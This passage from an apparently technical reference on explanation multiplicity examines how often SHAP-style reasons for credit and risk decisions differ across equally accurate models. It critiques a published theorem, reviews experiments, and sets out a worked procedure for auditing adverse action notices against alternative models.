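Thackshanaramana argues that disagreement follows from the model family. The theorem concerns pairs of models that make the same decisions on the data, and measures how similarly their attributions rank the inputs. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The agreement gap is

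$$\Delta=\rho_{\text{tree, tree}}-\rho_{\text{tree, linear}}$$

or the average agreement between two tree models minus the average agreement between a tree model and a linear one. If the true relationship between inputs and outcomes contains an interaction, the theorem puts this gap above some positive constant, however much data the models have. Thackshanaramana adds that the gap is zero only if the true relationship is additive or the two families can represent the same functions.

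The proof starts with linear models, where each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average, so it cannot depend on the other inputs. In a tree model trained on data with an interaction, an input's Shapley value does depend on the others. As the training data grow, two tree models that make the same decisions converge on the same Shapley values, but a tree model and a linear model cannot, because only the tree model's values reflect the interaction.

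The interaction and additive scores show that the families do differ, but the proof does not establish the guarantee. Its formula for linear models starts from linked values, then replaces each missing input's expected value given the known inputs with that input's overall average. This is valid only if the known inputs carry no information about the missing ones. For the score $2a$, the formula gives 4 and 0, but the linked values are 2 and 2. The formula is correct for unlinked values, as Chen and colleagues state, so the proof could use those throughout.

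That repair would undermine the step about tree models. Thackshanaramana argues that two trees with the same decisions must reach the same attributions because both approach the same function on the data. But unlinked values also depend on profiles outside the data, where the trees may differ. Even on the data, trees that make the same decisions need not converge to the same scores. A tree with three levels can reproduce any score on eight profiles, so one tree could match the interaction score and another the additive score. The two trees would make the same decisions on any number of records, but the rank correlation between their attributions for the refused applicant would be about −0.87.

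Thackshanaramana defines a model as returning 0 or 1, so an explanation would be of the decision, which would avoid this problem. But the formula for linear models explains the score before a cut-off is applied. It fails for decisions because, although the additive score is linear, the decision depends on all three factors together, so each gets one third. Another way to save the argument is to assume that both trees' scores approach the true risk of default. The argument would then depend mainly on that assumption, and the shared decisions would add little.

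The convergence argument would apply equally to a tree ensemble and a neural network, since it uses nothing specific to trees and both models can approximate almost any score if they are allowed to grow. The theorem makes an exception for model families that can represent the same functions. That exception should then cover this pair, yet Thackshanaramana extends the result to neural networks.

The requirement that both models make the same decisions can also leave the theorem with no pair of models to compare. In the proof's example, the outcome depends on whether the product of two inputs exceeds a threshold, which no linear model can represent. With enough varied records, no linear model would make the same decisions as an accurate tree on all of them. The proof's last step has a smaller gap, because it counts cases in which an input's attribution changes sign between the two models, and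 a change of sign need not alter the ranking. For example, attributions of 5 and 0.1 rank the inputs in the same order as 5 and −0.1.

Duplicated inputs challenge the claim that the gap vanishes when the true relationship is additive. Let the true score be $2a+1.5c$, where $a$ and $u$ are again always equal and $c$ is a third, independent input. Suppose the tree software breaks ties by choosing the input listed first, so every tree model uses $a$ and ignores $u$. Ridge regression divides the weight equally between $a$ and $u$, because that gives the smallest penalty. For an applicant with $a=u=c=2$ and averages of 0, the unlinked values approach the following:

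| Model | $a$ | $u$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tree model | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Ridge regression | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The tree models agree perfectly with each other, but their rank correlation with ridge regression is 0. The agreement gap for this applicant is 1 even though there is no interaction, and more data would not change it. Linked values are 2, 2 and 3 for every model, so using them would remove the gap, but the theorem's formula for linear models would then be wrong.

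Simulations by Caraker and colleagues also cast doubt on the claim that tree models converge. They generated outcomes from an additive formula in which two correlated inputs had equal effects, then trained boosted tree models with different random seeds. Pairs of models ranked the two inputs in opposite orders about half the time. The samples were finite, so this doesn't disprove a claim about unlimited data, and two equally important inputs are an extreme case. They also report that switching to "interventional" values didn't help, but caution that their software does not compute linked values exactly.

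These objections concern the proof. Thackshanaramana's measurements of how often real models disagree do not depend on it.

### What more data can settle

Parikh distinguishes three kinds of causes of multiplicity: statistical causes, which shrink as data accumulate; structural causes, which persist; and procedural causes, which come from the developers' choices. The worked examples include all three.

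Exact duplicates are a structural cause. A million more customers with the same credit limit would leave $2a$, $2u$ and $a+u$ tied. To break the tie, the bank would need different data, such as records of customers with other limits. Ridge regression always selects $a+u$, but Mukundan and colleagues observe that such a penalty can select a model even when the data are not enough to identify it as the right one. The software's rule for breaking ties is a procedural cause. A bank could keep that rule fixed and get the same reasons every time it retrained, but the reasons would still depend on the order of its columns.

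More data of the same kind does help with close duplicates, but slowly. Moving one unit of weight reduces accuracy by one-fiftieth as much at a correlation of 0.98 as at zero, so the bank would need about 50 times as many records to detect the difference. It would also have to treat that small difference as a reason to prefer one model. An auditor who accepts every model within a fixed tolerance of the best would keep accepting both, however precisely the bank measured the difference.

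If the interaction score and the additive score are both meant to track the risk of default, data on outcomes can distinguish between them. The scores differ for six of the eight profiles, and the bank lends to people with each of those six, so it will eventually see how often those borrowers default. Checking only whether the bank's decisions were right would miss this evidence, because the two scores always lead to the same decision.

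Models A and B in the running example disagree about people with no missed payments and a two-year history. A bank that deployed Model A would lend to them and could find out whether their risk was closer to 8 or 30 per cent, whereas a bank that deployed Model B would refuse them and never find out.

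## How often the reasons differ in experiments

The scores in the previous section were chosen to disagree, but researchers have also trained models on real records and counted how often the reasons differ. The rates range from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent, largely because the studies count different things.

### A comparison across 24 datasets

Thackshanaramana compared five types of model on 24 public datasets, which range from 208 to 45,211 records and from 4 to 856 inputs. Four were tree ensembles (a random forest and boosted trees from three widely used programs, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), and the fifth was a logistic regression. All five used default settings, and training each type on every dataset with three random seeds produced 360 models.

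The analysis kept only test cases on which all five models made the same decision, an average of 68.3 per cent of the total. Each case gives ten pairs of models, so the study's 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 cases. For each pair, Thackshanaramana computed SHAP values under both models and measured how similarly they ranked the inputs. He counted a rank correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, which occurred in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. This share depends heavily on the threshold, falling to 18.0 per cent at 0.3 and rising to 57.7 per cent at 0.7.

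The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that the model family drives the disagreement, but the results for individual pairs suggest a more gradual pattern. The three boosting programs had correlations of 0.71 to 0.73 with one another, 0.59 to 0.61 with the random forest, and 0.41 to 0.43 with the logistic regression. Switching from boosting to a random forest, which is also a tree model, therefore lowered agreement by about 0.12, compared with about 0.30 for switching to logistic regression.

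Rates also varied widely between datasets. Substantial disagreement affected 12.3 per cent of pairs for a banknote dataset with four inputs, and 61.4 per cent for a text dataset with 856 inputs.

Rank correlation is a poor guide to which reasons an applicant would read, because it gives the least important inputs as much weight as the most important. Suppose two models with twenty inputs rank the first four in the same order but the other sixteen in opposite orders. Their rank correlation is about −0.02, yet a notice with four reasons would be the same under both. Now suppose the two models rank the inputs in the same order, except that the first model's main reason comes fifth under the second. The correlation is about 0.98, but a four-reason notice based on the second model would omit the first model's main reason.

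Thackshanaramana's count of the three most important inputs is more useful here. On 20 datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs of models differed in at least one of the three, though only 8.0 per cent had none in common. Among pairs of a tree model and the logistic regression, 87.6 per cent differed in at least one. Since every case gives six tree pairs and four mixed pairs, the rate for pairs of tree models works out to about 70 per cent. A bank that replaced one tree model with another would therefore often change a list of three reasons.

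### Weak points in the comparison

The logistic regressions had an average accuracy of 0.792, against 0.818 for the random forests and 0.823 to 0.827 for the boosted trees. An auditor with a tolerance of two percentage points would exclude a logistic regression that far behind. Some of the disagreement between model families may therefore come from comparing more accurate models with less accurate ones. Restricting the analysis to cases on which the models agree doesn't remove this problem, because a less accurate model can reach the same decisions from poorer risk estimates.

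The study also used different software to explain the two families, TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling altered files, so its results vary between runs, but this variance was only 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. Repeated runs cannot detect a systematic difference between two methods, such as the one that path-dependent TreeSHAP can introduce. Applying both methods to the same tree model would have been a better check.

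When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model instead, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The correlation between tree models barely changed, at 0.658, but the correlation between tree models and the logistic regression rose to 0.580. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's own linear models hiding some of the difference between families. The mismatch between the two SHAP methods could be another cause. The LIME test also covered only five datasets, so the choice of datasets may explain some of the change.

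Neural networks fit the account least well. A separate experiment compared three families:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Pairs with correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

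The reasons from two neural networks matched only slightly more than those from a linear model and a tree model. Thackshanaramana attributes this to randomness in training and acknowledges that the theorem about model families doesn't cover it. For a bank that uses a neural network, the reasons from another neural network could be nearly as likely to differ as those from a model in another family.

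Thackshanaramana's main evidence that model family matters more than chance is an experiment that trained and tested every model on the same records. On 20 datasets, XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, and 61.9 per cent of comparisons fell below 0.5. Two XGBoost models with different seeds always had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana takes this to mean that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement.

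The agreement may be perfect simply because changing the seed had no effect. Boosting software needs random numbers when it samples records or inputs for each tree. If XGBoost does no such sampling under its default settings, the experiment would have compared each model with a copy of itself and would not have measured how well different tree models agree. In the main study, XGBoost and LightGBM, which are different models, had an average correlation of 0.734.

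### The census and COMPAS cases

Thackshanaramana also examined Adult, a dataset of American census records that researchers use to predict whether people have high incomes. It isn't on the study's list of 24 datasets. XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction for each of 200 people, but the models' three leading inputs differed in at least one place for 99.5 per cent of them. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression favoured education, sex and age.

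The two lists overlap more than they appear to, because "relationship" includes values such as husband and wife, which reveal both sex and marital status. Thackshanaramana points out that a fairness audit would flag sex as a leading reason under logistic regression but not under XGBoost. An auditor who cleared XGBoost on that basis could miss that it uses the same information through "relationship".

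The coding of the data may also have contributed, although Thackshanaramana doesn't report how the study turned categories into numbers. If it numbered the occupations, a linear model's prediction could only rise or fall steadily with an arbitrary number, so the model could make little use of occupation, whereas a tree could split the numbers wherever that improved its predictions. The three inputs that logistic regression ranked highest don't have this problem, because two are ordinary numbers and the third has only two values. Giving each occupation its own yes-or-no input might have produced a different list from the same model family.

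In the COMPAS case from the start of this reference, both models classed the defendant as high-risk, but their largest reasons differed. The full lists are closer than that contrast suggests:

| Input | Share under XGBoost | Share under logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 24% | 42% |
| Degree of the charge | 18% | 8% |
| Juvenile felonies | 11% | not listed |
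| Sex | 9% | 16% |
| Race | not listed | 5% |

Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between these lists. But each list already adds up to 100 per cent, so the unlisted inputs should count as zero, which raises the correlation to about 0.66. By the study's own threshold, this pair would not substantially disagree.

An unordered list of two reasons would include prior convictions and age under either model. A third reason would be the degree of the charge under XGBoost and sex under logistic regression. This difference matters more than the order of the first two, because a defendant told that sex raised his score might have grounds for a legal challenge. Across the COMPAS dataset, 39.7 per cent of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5.

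### Training the same kind of model again

A bank that keeps the same model family still has to retrain its model from time to time. Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, trained the same kind of model hundreds of times and clustered the resulting explanations. The logistic regression experiments used medical records of 569 tumours and the COMPAS records. Bensmail split each dataset into training and test sets in ten ways, with 1,000 runs per split.

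With a fixed penalty on large weights, logistic regression gave essentially the same explanation every time. When Bensmail varied the strength of the penalty by a factor of 10,000, the explanations formed two or three clusters for the tumour data and two for COMPAS. Accuracy hardly changed. In one split of the tumour data, the two clusters had average accuracies of 0.971 and 0.963. Developers routinely try several penalties and keep one, and that choice can change the explanation.

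The clusters may not be distinct kinds of explanation. Bensmail chose the number of clusters using a silhouette score, which measures how well separated they are and has a maximum of 1. The tumour data scored between 0.54 and 0.65. Points spread evenly along a straight line score about 0.63 when split in half, even though no gap separates the halves. Bensmail also observes that the explanations change smoothly with the penalty, so the clusters may be sections of one continuous range.

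A later version of the work gives better evidence about the effect of chance in training. Bensmail divided the Adult data in five ways and trained 200 neural networks on each division, with accuracy of about 0.853. Only the randomness of training varied within each division, yet the explanations always formed two clusters, and similar clusters usually reappeared across divisions. The explanations for networks trained on the tumour data formed a single cluster, so stability depended on the data as well as the type of model.

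For one person in the Adult data, two networks, one from each cluster, gave probabilities of 0.500 that differed by only 0.0001. Capital gains counted strongly against a high-income prediction under one network and only weakly under the other. However, the number of clusters does not measure how many people would receive different reasons.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) had earlier trained networks repeatedly to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays and to read handwritten digits, varying the random seed and other aspects of training. They reported that explanations were about 33 per cent consistent for the X-ray networks and 94 per cent for support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

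To obtain these percentages, the researchers trained a second classifier to guess which of two networks had produced an explanation. Consistency is 100 per cent if the classifier can only guess at random and zero if it is always right. A figure of 33 per cent means that the classifier was right about 83 per cent of the time, not that two-thirds of explanations had different main reasons. If one network's explanations always gave a single pixel slightly more importance than the other's did, consistency could be zero even though the most important parts of the image were the same. The 94 per cent figure comes from the digits, on which most of the individual networks scored between 0 and 7 per cent, so the contrast on the same data was even larger.

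Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested the sources of randomness in training separately. They trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the records, or only in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then compared the most important inputs for pairs of networks that assigned a case to the same class. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between these inputs the most. The differences between sources were smaller for images.

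A bank could therefore make its explanations more repeatable by fixing the starting weights, but that would give it no reason to prefer the explanations those weights happened to produce. According to Apicella and colleagues' review, Müller and colleagues (2023) had also examined the effects of starting weights, explanation method settings and changes to the model.

### Credit and insurance records

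The experiments by Brunet and colleagues are closer to a lender's situation. Their datasets include records of missed credit card payments (UCI Credit Card), serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) and motor insurance claims (Safe Driver). For each dataset, they compared the 36 best models from their search, which could differ in family, settings and seed. They also trained the best design 100 times, changing only the seed.

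They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people per dataset and took the three inputs with the largest values for each person, whether they raised or lowered the estimated risk. Two explanations matched only if they had the same three inputs with the same signs, in any order. They also counted contradictions, in which an input raised the estimated risk under one model and lowered it under the other, and was among the three largest for at least one of them. The ranges below cover two choices of reference for the Shapley values, an average applicant and a sample of 100 people.

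| Dataset | Different top three, best 36 models | Different top three, new seed only | Contradiction, best 36 models | Contradiction, new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 79.4–83.5% | 51.1–72.1% | 36.5–46.6% | 2.3–7.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 59.9–66.9% | 35.6–54.1% | 6.6–11.1% | 2.4–3.4% |
| Safe Driver | 76.6–78.4% | 43.4–48.1% | 13.0–19.2% | 0.2–0.8% |

Changing only the seed often changed the list, but it rarely reversed the effect of an important input. Such reversals were much more common among the 36 best models, especially on the UCI data. If a bank told an applicant that an input had counted against her, another of its best models might well have counted the same input in her favour.

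In all six comparisons, the top three inputs differed less often when the reference was the sample of 100 people than when it was the average applicant. The largest reduction was 21 percentage points, for the UCI networks that differed only in their seed. Disagreement between models therefore depends partly on the reference profile, and an auditor who used a different reference from the bank could find a very different rate. Lists of five inputs differed in up to 92.8 per cent of comparisons, more often than lists of three.

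Some of the differences on the UCI data may be trivial. The dataset contains separate inputs for a customer's repayment status in successive months, which are likely to be closely related. Two models could get much the same information from different months. The test would count that as a different top three, though a bank might describe both inputs as a recent delinquency.

Laberge and colleagues (2023) also found conflicting attributions among models in a Rashomon set, according to Thackshanaramana's review. They did not require the models to make the same prediction, so their results include both cases where only the reasons changed and cases where the prediction changed too.

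### Agreement on risk as a warning sign

Brunet and colleagues tested whether the reasons vary most between models for the people whose estimated risk varies most. An auditor with thousands of refusals to check might assume this and look for those applicants. For each of the 1,000 people, the researchers measured how strongly the models disagreed about risk and how often they agreed on the five most important inputs and their signs.

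On the UCI and Safe Driver data, disagreement over predictions was almost unrelated to the consistency of explanations, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so people whose risk estimates varied more tended to have less consistent explanations. The researchers concluded that disagreement over predictions does not reliably indicate disagreement over explanations.

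One person from the UCI data, for whom the models gave similar risk estimates, illustrates the problem. Repayment status in a particular month was among the five most important inputs for some models and raised the estimated risk, but for others it lowered the risk. An auditor who checked only people whose scores differed between models would have missed this case.

The number of good models is a weak guide to how much their explanations differ. In Apicella and colleagues' tabular experiments, changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within a given tolerance of the best than changing the order of the records did, but those networks disagreed more about both predictions and which inputs were important. On the image datasets, widening the tolerance admitted more networks but hardly changed the overlap between their explanations.

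### From attributions to notices

None of these experiments compared finished adverse action notices. A notice lists only reasons that counted against the applicant, whereas Brunet and colleagues also included inputs that lowered the applicant's estimated risk. They explained predictions for a general sample of people, many of whom a lender would have accepted. Among refused applicants, the reasons could differ more or less often than in the published results.

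The rates also count small and large changes alike. Suppose a bank's notice lists missed payments, high utilization and a short credit history. An alternative model might replace only the short history with recent inquiries, or replace all three. Both count as a different top three. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that partial changes are much more common, since about 92 per cent of pairs shared at least one of the top three. An applicant's notice would therefore often include some of the reasons another model would give, but she could not tell which ones.

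Grouping related inputs would probably remove some differences, including those between neighbouring months. Sudjianto and Burakov, who grouped their inputs, found that the leading reason differed in only about 7 per cent of cases, but they were comparing a trained model with the true formula, not with another trained model. They also point out that a bank can't tell from a large share for the group of card-borrowing inputs whether to cite high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Two models could agree on the group and still differ on which of these to cite.

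The published rates are even less informative about recourse. Brunet and colleagues and Thackshanaramana both leave the effect on recourse to future research. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pawelczyk and colleagues to support its claim that instability extends to recommended changes, but gives no rate. Attribution studies cannot supply one, because two scores can rank an applicant's reasons differently and still lead to the same advice about how to get accepted, as the interaction score and the additive score did in the previous section.

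### What public data leave open

Only two of the 24 datasets in Thackshanaramana's study concern decisions to grant credit, and together they contain 1,690 records. The other two in its finance category concern bank marketing and detecting forged banknotes. Brunet and colleagues' credit data are more relevant, but come from public collections that may contain far fewer records and inputs than a large lender's files.

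This could raise or lower the rate. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that models agreed more on their explanations as the number of training records increased, so large lenders might see less disagreement. But lenders may also have more inputs, and Thackshanaramana found that agreement tended to fall as the number of inputs rose. On datasets with more than 50 inputs, the average correlation between tree models and logistic regression was only 0.287.

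Lenders also constrain their models in ways that most of these experiments did not. If every candidate model followed Wells Fargo's rule about overdue accounts, for example, those accounts would count in the same direction in every model, though their rank could still differ. Thackshanaramana used default settings throughout, while a bank would normally tune its models and reject any that seemed implausible.

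The public results show that disagreement can be common on realistic credit records, even between models that differ only in a random seed. They do not give a rate that a regulator could apply to a particular bank, because that rate would depend on which models the bank could reasonably have deployed, how it groups its inputs, which reference profile it uses and how many reasons it prints.

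## How an audit against alternative models would work

To find out how often the reasons would differ at a particular bank, an auditor has to build alternative models from that bank's records and explain its refusals under each one. Researchers have tried out most of the steps, though more often to compare predictions than to compare reasons. She should first confirm that the notice gives the deployed model's own reasons, because a false notice breaks the law whatever other models would say. For a single refusal, she would then do the following:

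1. Preserve the applicant's file, the version of the deployed model, the cut-off and the notice.
2. Fix the reason categories, the number of reasons per notice, the explanation method, the scale of the score and the reference profile.
3. Choose a measure of accuracy and a tolerance.
4. Build alternative models according to a written search plan, and discard those outside the tolerance.
5. Set aside any alternative that would have accepted the applicant, and report these separately.
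6. Compute the applicant's reasons under each remaining alternative.
7. Compare them with the reasons on the notice.
8. Apply a pass rule written before step 4.

An alternative model that accepts the applicant cannot be included in the comparison because it yields no reasons for refusal. That acceptance still belongs in the report, since she would probably care more about it than about a change in the reasons.

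In step 2, the auditor must decide how to select reasons and where to set each alternative model's cut-off. Shanklin and colleagues read the examples in Regulation B's commentary as benchmarks that leave room for different ways of selecting reasons, so the auditor should normally use the bank's method. If that method compares refused applicants with people who only just passed, each alternative model will have its own comparison group. The auditor can keep the bank's original group, which isolates the effect of changing the model, or form a new group for each alternative, which shows what notice the bank would have sent had it used that model. The simplest way to set each alternative's cut-off is to have it refuse the same share of applicants as the deployed model.

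The auditor has to make the comparison in step 7 person by person, because totals can hide most of the change. When Sudjianto and Burakov switched reference groups, the most common leading reason went from 57 to 51 per cent of applicants and the next most common from 26 to 33 per cent. But the leading reason changed for 32 per cent of refused applicants.

### One refusal under five models

Suppose a bank sorts its inputs into three categories (delinquency, utilization and length of history) and gives two reasons per notice. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) used these categories and a fourth, inquiries, and found that SHAP could rank them in different orders under equally accurate models. The auditor here accepts any model whose AUC is within 0.02 of the best one found. Five alternatives qualify:

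| Model | Type | AUC | Decision | Reasons, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Boosted trees | 0.800 | Refuse | Delinquency, utilization |
| Alternative 1 | Neural network | 0.798 | Refuse | Delinquency, history |
| Alternative 2 | Boosted trees | 0.801 | Refuse | Utilization, delinquency |
| Alternative 3 | Logistic regression | 0.785 | Refuse | History, utilization |
| Alternative 4 | Boosted trees | 0.802 | Refuse | Delinquency, utilization |
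| Alternative 5 | Random forest | 0.796 | Accept | None |

The auditor reports alternative 5 separately and compares the rest. One simple measure is the support for each reason, meaning the share of refusing models that produce it. Support is 4/5 for both delinquency and utilization, and 2/5 for history. These figures include the deployed model, even though its own notice is being audited. Among the four alternatives alone, support falls to 3/4 for delinquency and utilization and rises to 2/4 for history.

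Another measure is overlap, the number of reasons two notices share divided by the number of distinct reasons in the two combined. Alternatives 2 and 4 give the same two reasons as the deployed model, so their overlap with its notice is 1. Alternatives 1 and 3 each share one of three distinct reasons with it, so their overlap is 1/3. The mean overlap is 2/3.

Other measures yield different levels of agreement from the same results. All four alternatives share at least one reason with the notice, two give the same pair, two give the same first reason, and only one gives the same pair in the same order. An auditor could therefore report agreement of 100, 50 or 25 per cent. The strictest measure would suit the ordered key factors of the Fair Credit Reporting Act but would be too strict for an adverse action notice.

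An auditor who sets a pass mark for overlap also needs to state the number of categories, because that number affects how often notices agree by chance. With three categories and two reasons per notice, two notices filled in at random would have an average overlap of 5/9, so 2/3 is only a little better than guessing. With ten categories, the random average would be about 0.14, and 2/3 would be strong agreement.

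### How close is close enough

Whether this notice passes depends on the tolerance. If the auditor had set a tolerance of 0.005, alternative 3 would have dropped out and the mean overlap would have been 7/9. At 0.002, only alternatives 2 and 4 would have remained, with an overlap of 1. With a pass mark of 0.75, the notice fails at a tolerance of 0.02 and passes at 0.005 and 0.002.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose basing the tolerance on how precisely the test data can measure performance. If a model classifies 80 per cent of 1,000 test cases correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either way. With 100,000 cases it extends only 0.25 points. A bank with more test data would therefore have to account for fewer alternative models. This fits the argument they take from Creel and Hellman that using a model does no moral harm if it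 is demonstrably the most accurate. The intervals are somewhat wider than necessary, though, because testing two models on the same people measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than the accuracy of either one.

A statistical tolerance can also be too narrow. If the bank chose a model with an AUC 0.003 below its best candidate's because the model was easier to maintain, it has shown that it considers a gap of that size unimportant. An auditor could reasonably adopt a tolerance at least that wide.

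Researchers' tolerances vary so much that their labels are of little help. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the tolerance relative to the lowest loss. If the best model has an error rate of 20 per cent, a relative tolerance of 5 per cent admits models with error rates up to 21 per cent, whereas an absolute tolerance of five percentage points admits rates up to 25 per cent. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, keeps every model whose AUC is at least 95 per cent of the best. On one credit card dataset the best AUC was 0.9946, so a model with an AUC of 0.945 would have qualified. That model would rank about ten times as many pairs of customers wrongly, and few banks would consider the two models equal. Thackshanaramana states no tolerance, but puts the less accurate logistic regressions in the same Rashomon set as the boosted trees.

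### Building the alternatives

The easiest method is to retrain the bank's type of model with different seeds and settings. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, show that this misses much of the disagreement among accurate models unless the training records vary too. In their artificial data, half the cases had outcomes as random as a coin toss, so good models should split evenly on them. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 records, the accurate ones made similar predictions on those cases. Training only 200 trees, each on a new random draw of 800 of those records, came much closer to an even split. Resampling also worked well on American census data about employment.

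An auditor can also search across model families. Cavus used automated software to train up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets, drawing on boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and penalised linear models. Between 45 and 100 per cent of the candidates fell within the tolerance. This search takes little computation, but 20 models is a small sample. The auditor should also require each alternative to meet the constraints the bank imposed on its own model, such as Wells Fargo's rule about overdue accounts.

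Another method tests a stated reason directly. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes refitting a model with one input removed at a time, keeping the training and test records fixed. In its heart disease example, some of the resulting rules picked out almost or exactly the same patients using different measurements. An auditor could remove all the inputs in the utilization category and retrain. If accuracy stayed within the tolerance and the new model still refused the applicant, the auditor would have found a qualifying model for which utilization could not be a stated reason. Testing ten categories this way would require ten retrained models.

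For some simple models, software can list nearly the whole Rashomon set. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) do this for small decision trees with yes-or-no inputs in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*. They score each tree by its number of errors plus a penalty for every leaf (an end point where the tree gives its prediction), and look for all trees within, say, 3 per cent of the lowest score. With 20 inputs and four levels of splits, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. Their software, PRAXIS, starts at the top and considers each possible first split. It completes the tree on both sides with a fast approximate method, and abandons the split if the completed tree scores too badly. Otherwise it repeats the process on each side.

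This shortcut can discard a split that would have led to a good tree, but the loss seems small. On datasets where an exact method could also finish, PRAXIS found at least 98 per cent of the qualifying trees on average. On a credit dataset with 30,000 records and 225 inputs, PRAXIS took 26 seconds and the exact method took about 18 hours. PRAXIS does not cover ensembles of hundreds of trees, which many lenders use. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, note that it isn't feasible to list every qualifying model in families such as neural networks, so anyone studying them has to rely on samples.

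### What a sample misses

A sample of retrained trees can evidently miss almost every qualifying tree and still find most of the people about whom those trees disagree. Heile and colleagues retrained a fast tree-building method on resampled records for as long as PRAXIS had run. On four large datasets, this found either none of the qualifying trees or a small fraction of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues compared 500 retrained trees with a complete list of more than two million for the COMPAS data. For 52.0 per cent of defendants, at least two models in the complete list disagreed. The sample revealed disagreement about 43.5 per cent, so it missed about one in six of the people in dispute. Neither comparison measured disagreement over reasons.

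A complete list gives equal weight to every qualifying tree, including trees that ordinary training would hardly ever produce, while retraining favours the models a bank might have ended up with. The retrained sample is arguably the better guide for an auditor who wants to know what the bank could easily have deployed.

Drawing models evenly from the set is difficult. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) explains that changing a good model's predictions at random almost always makes them too inaccurate to qualify. The paper's method instead starts from the original predictions and reconsiders them one at a time, staying within the tolerance throughout. However, this produces lists of predictions without working models, so an auditor could not use them to compute reasons.

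A directed search needs far fewer models. Hsu and Calmon adjust a trained neural network's weights to push one person's score as far as possible in each direction, stopping when the overall loss exceeds the tolerance. The search found more variation in scores than training 100 networks from random starting weights. They prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, two models are enough to capture the full spread, by their measure, of one person's scores. An auditor could adapt the search to reduce a stated reason's share instead of the score, although they did not test that.

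Every sample of qualifying models is incomplete. If one model in the sample omits utilization, training more models cannot change that finding, but if none of 500 omits it, the next one still might. Hsu and Calmon warn that measuring multiplicity from only part of the set underestimates it. This applies to questions about whether any model disagrees, but an average such as mean overlap can rise or fall as the sample grows.

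Adding near-copies of a model can easily change the mean overlap. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) observes that a Rashomon set need not be diverse, and recommends thinning it so that the most common pattern of predictions does not dominate the others. In the worked example, adding six retrained copies of the deployed model that all give the same two reasons it does would raise mean overlap from 0.67 to 0.87. The notice would then pass, even though the auditor would have learned very little from the copies. One remedy is to average within each model family first and then across families.

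### A reliability score for one person

Thackshanaramana combines the comparisons for one person into a single number, the Explanation Reliability Score. For $k$ models that make the same decision about person $\mathbf{x}$, it is the average rank correlation between all pairs of their attributions:

$$R(\mathbf{x})=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\varphi_{M_i}(\mathbf{x}),\varphi_{M_j}(\mathbf{x})\bigr)$$

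Here $\varphi_{M_i}(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of attributions under model $M_i$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Thackshanaramana would report the explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7. If the score is from 0.5 to 0.7, the explanation is tentative and the firm should disclose the uncertainty. If it is below 0.5, no single explanation should count as definitive.

To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and checked it against a fifth. The fifth model agreed in 89.2 per cent of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1 per cent of those below 0.5. Thackshanaramana describes the second figure as barely better than random overlap in the top inputs, so "agreement" seems to mean sharing leading inputs. The gap between the figures suggests that the score is informative. But the thresholds came from the same datasets as the validation, and Thackshanaramana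 calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees.

Thackshanaramana's worked example uses the COMPAS defendant from the previous section, for whom the reported correlation of 0.30 between XGBoost and logistic regression is too low. Even the four inputs that appear in both lists give a higher figure:

| Input | Rank under XGBoost | Rank under logistic regression | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
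| Prior convictions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of the charge | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Sex | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 4}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0.60$$

The correlation of 0.66 calculated earlier uses all six listed inputs. The study's version of COMPAS has seven, and counting the seventh as zero under both models raises the correlation to 0.72. The number of unimportant inputs the auditor includes can therefore determine whether the same two explanations meet the 0.7 threshold. The reported score for this defendant, averaged over all ten pairs of models, is 0.38. Replacing this pair's 0.30 with 0.66 would raise the score only to about 0.42, which would still indicate low reliability if the other nine correlations are right.

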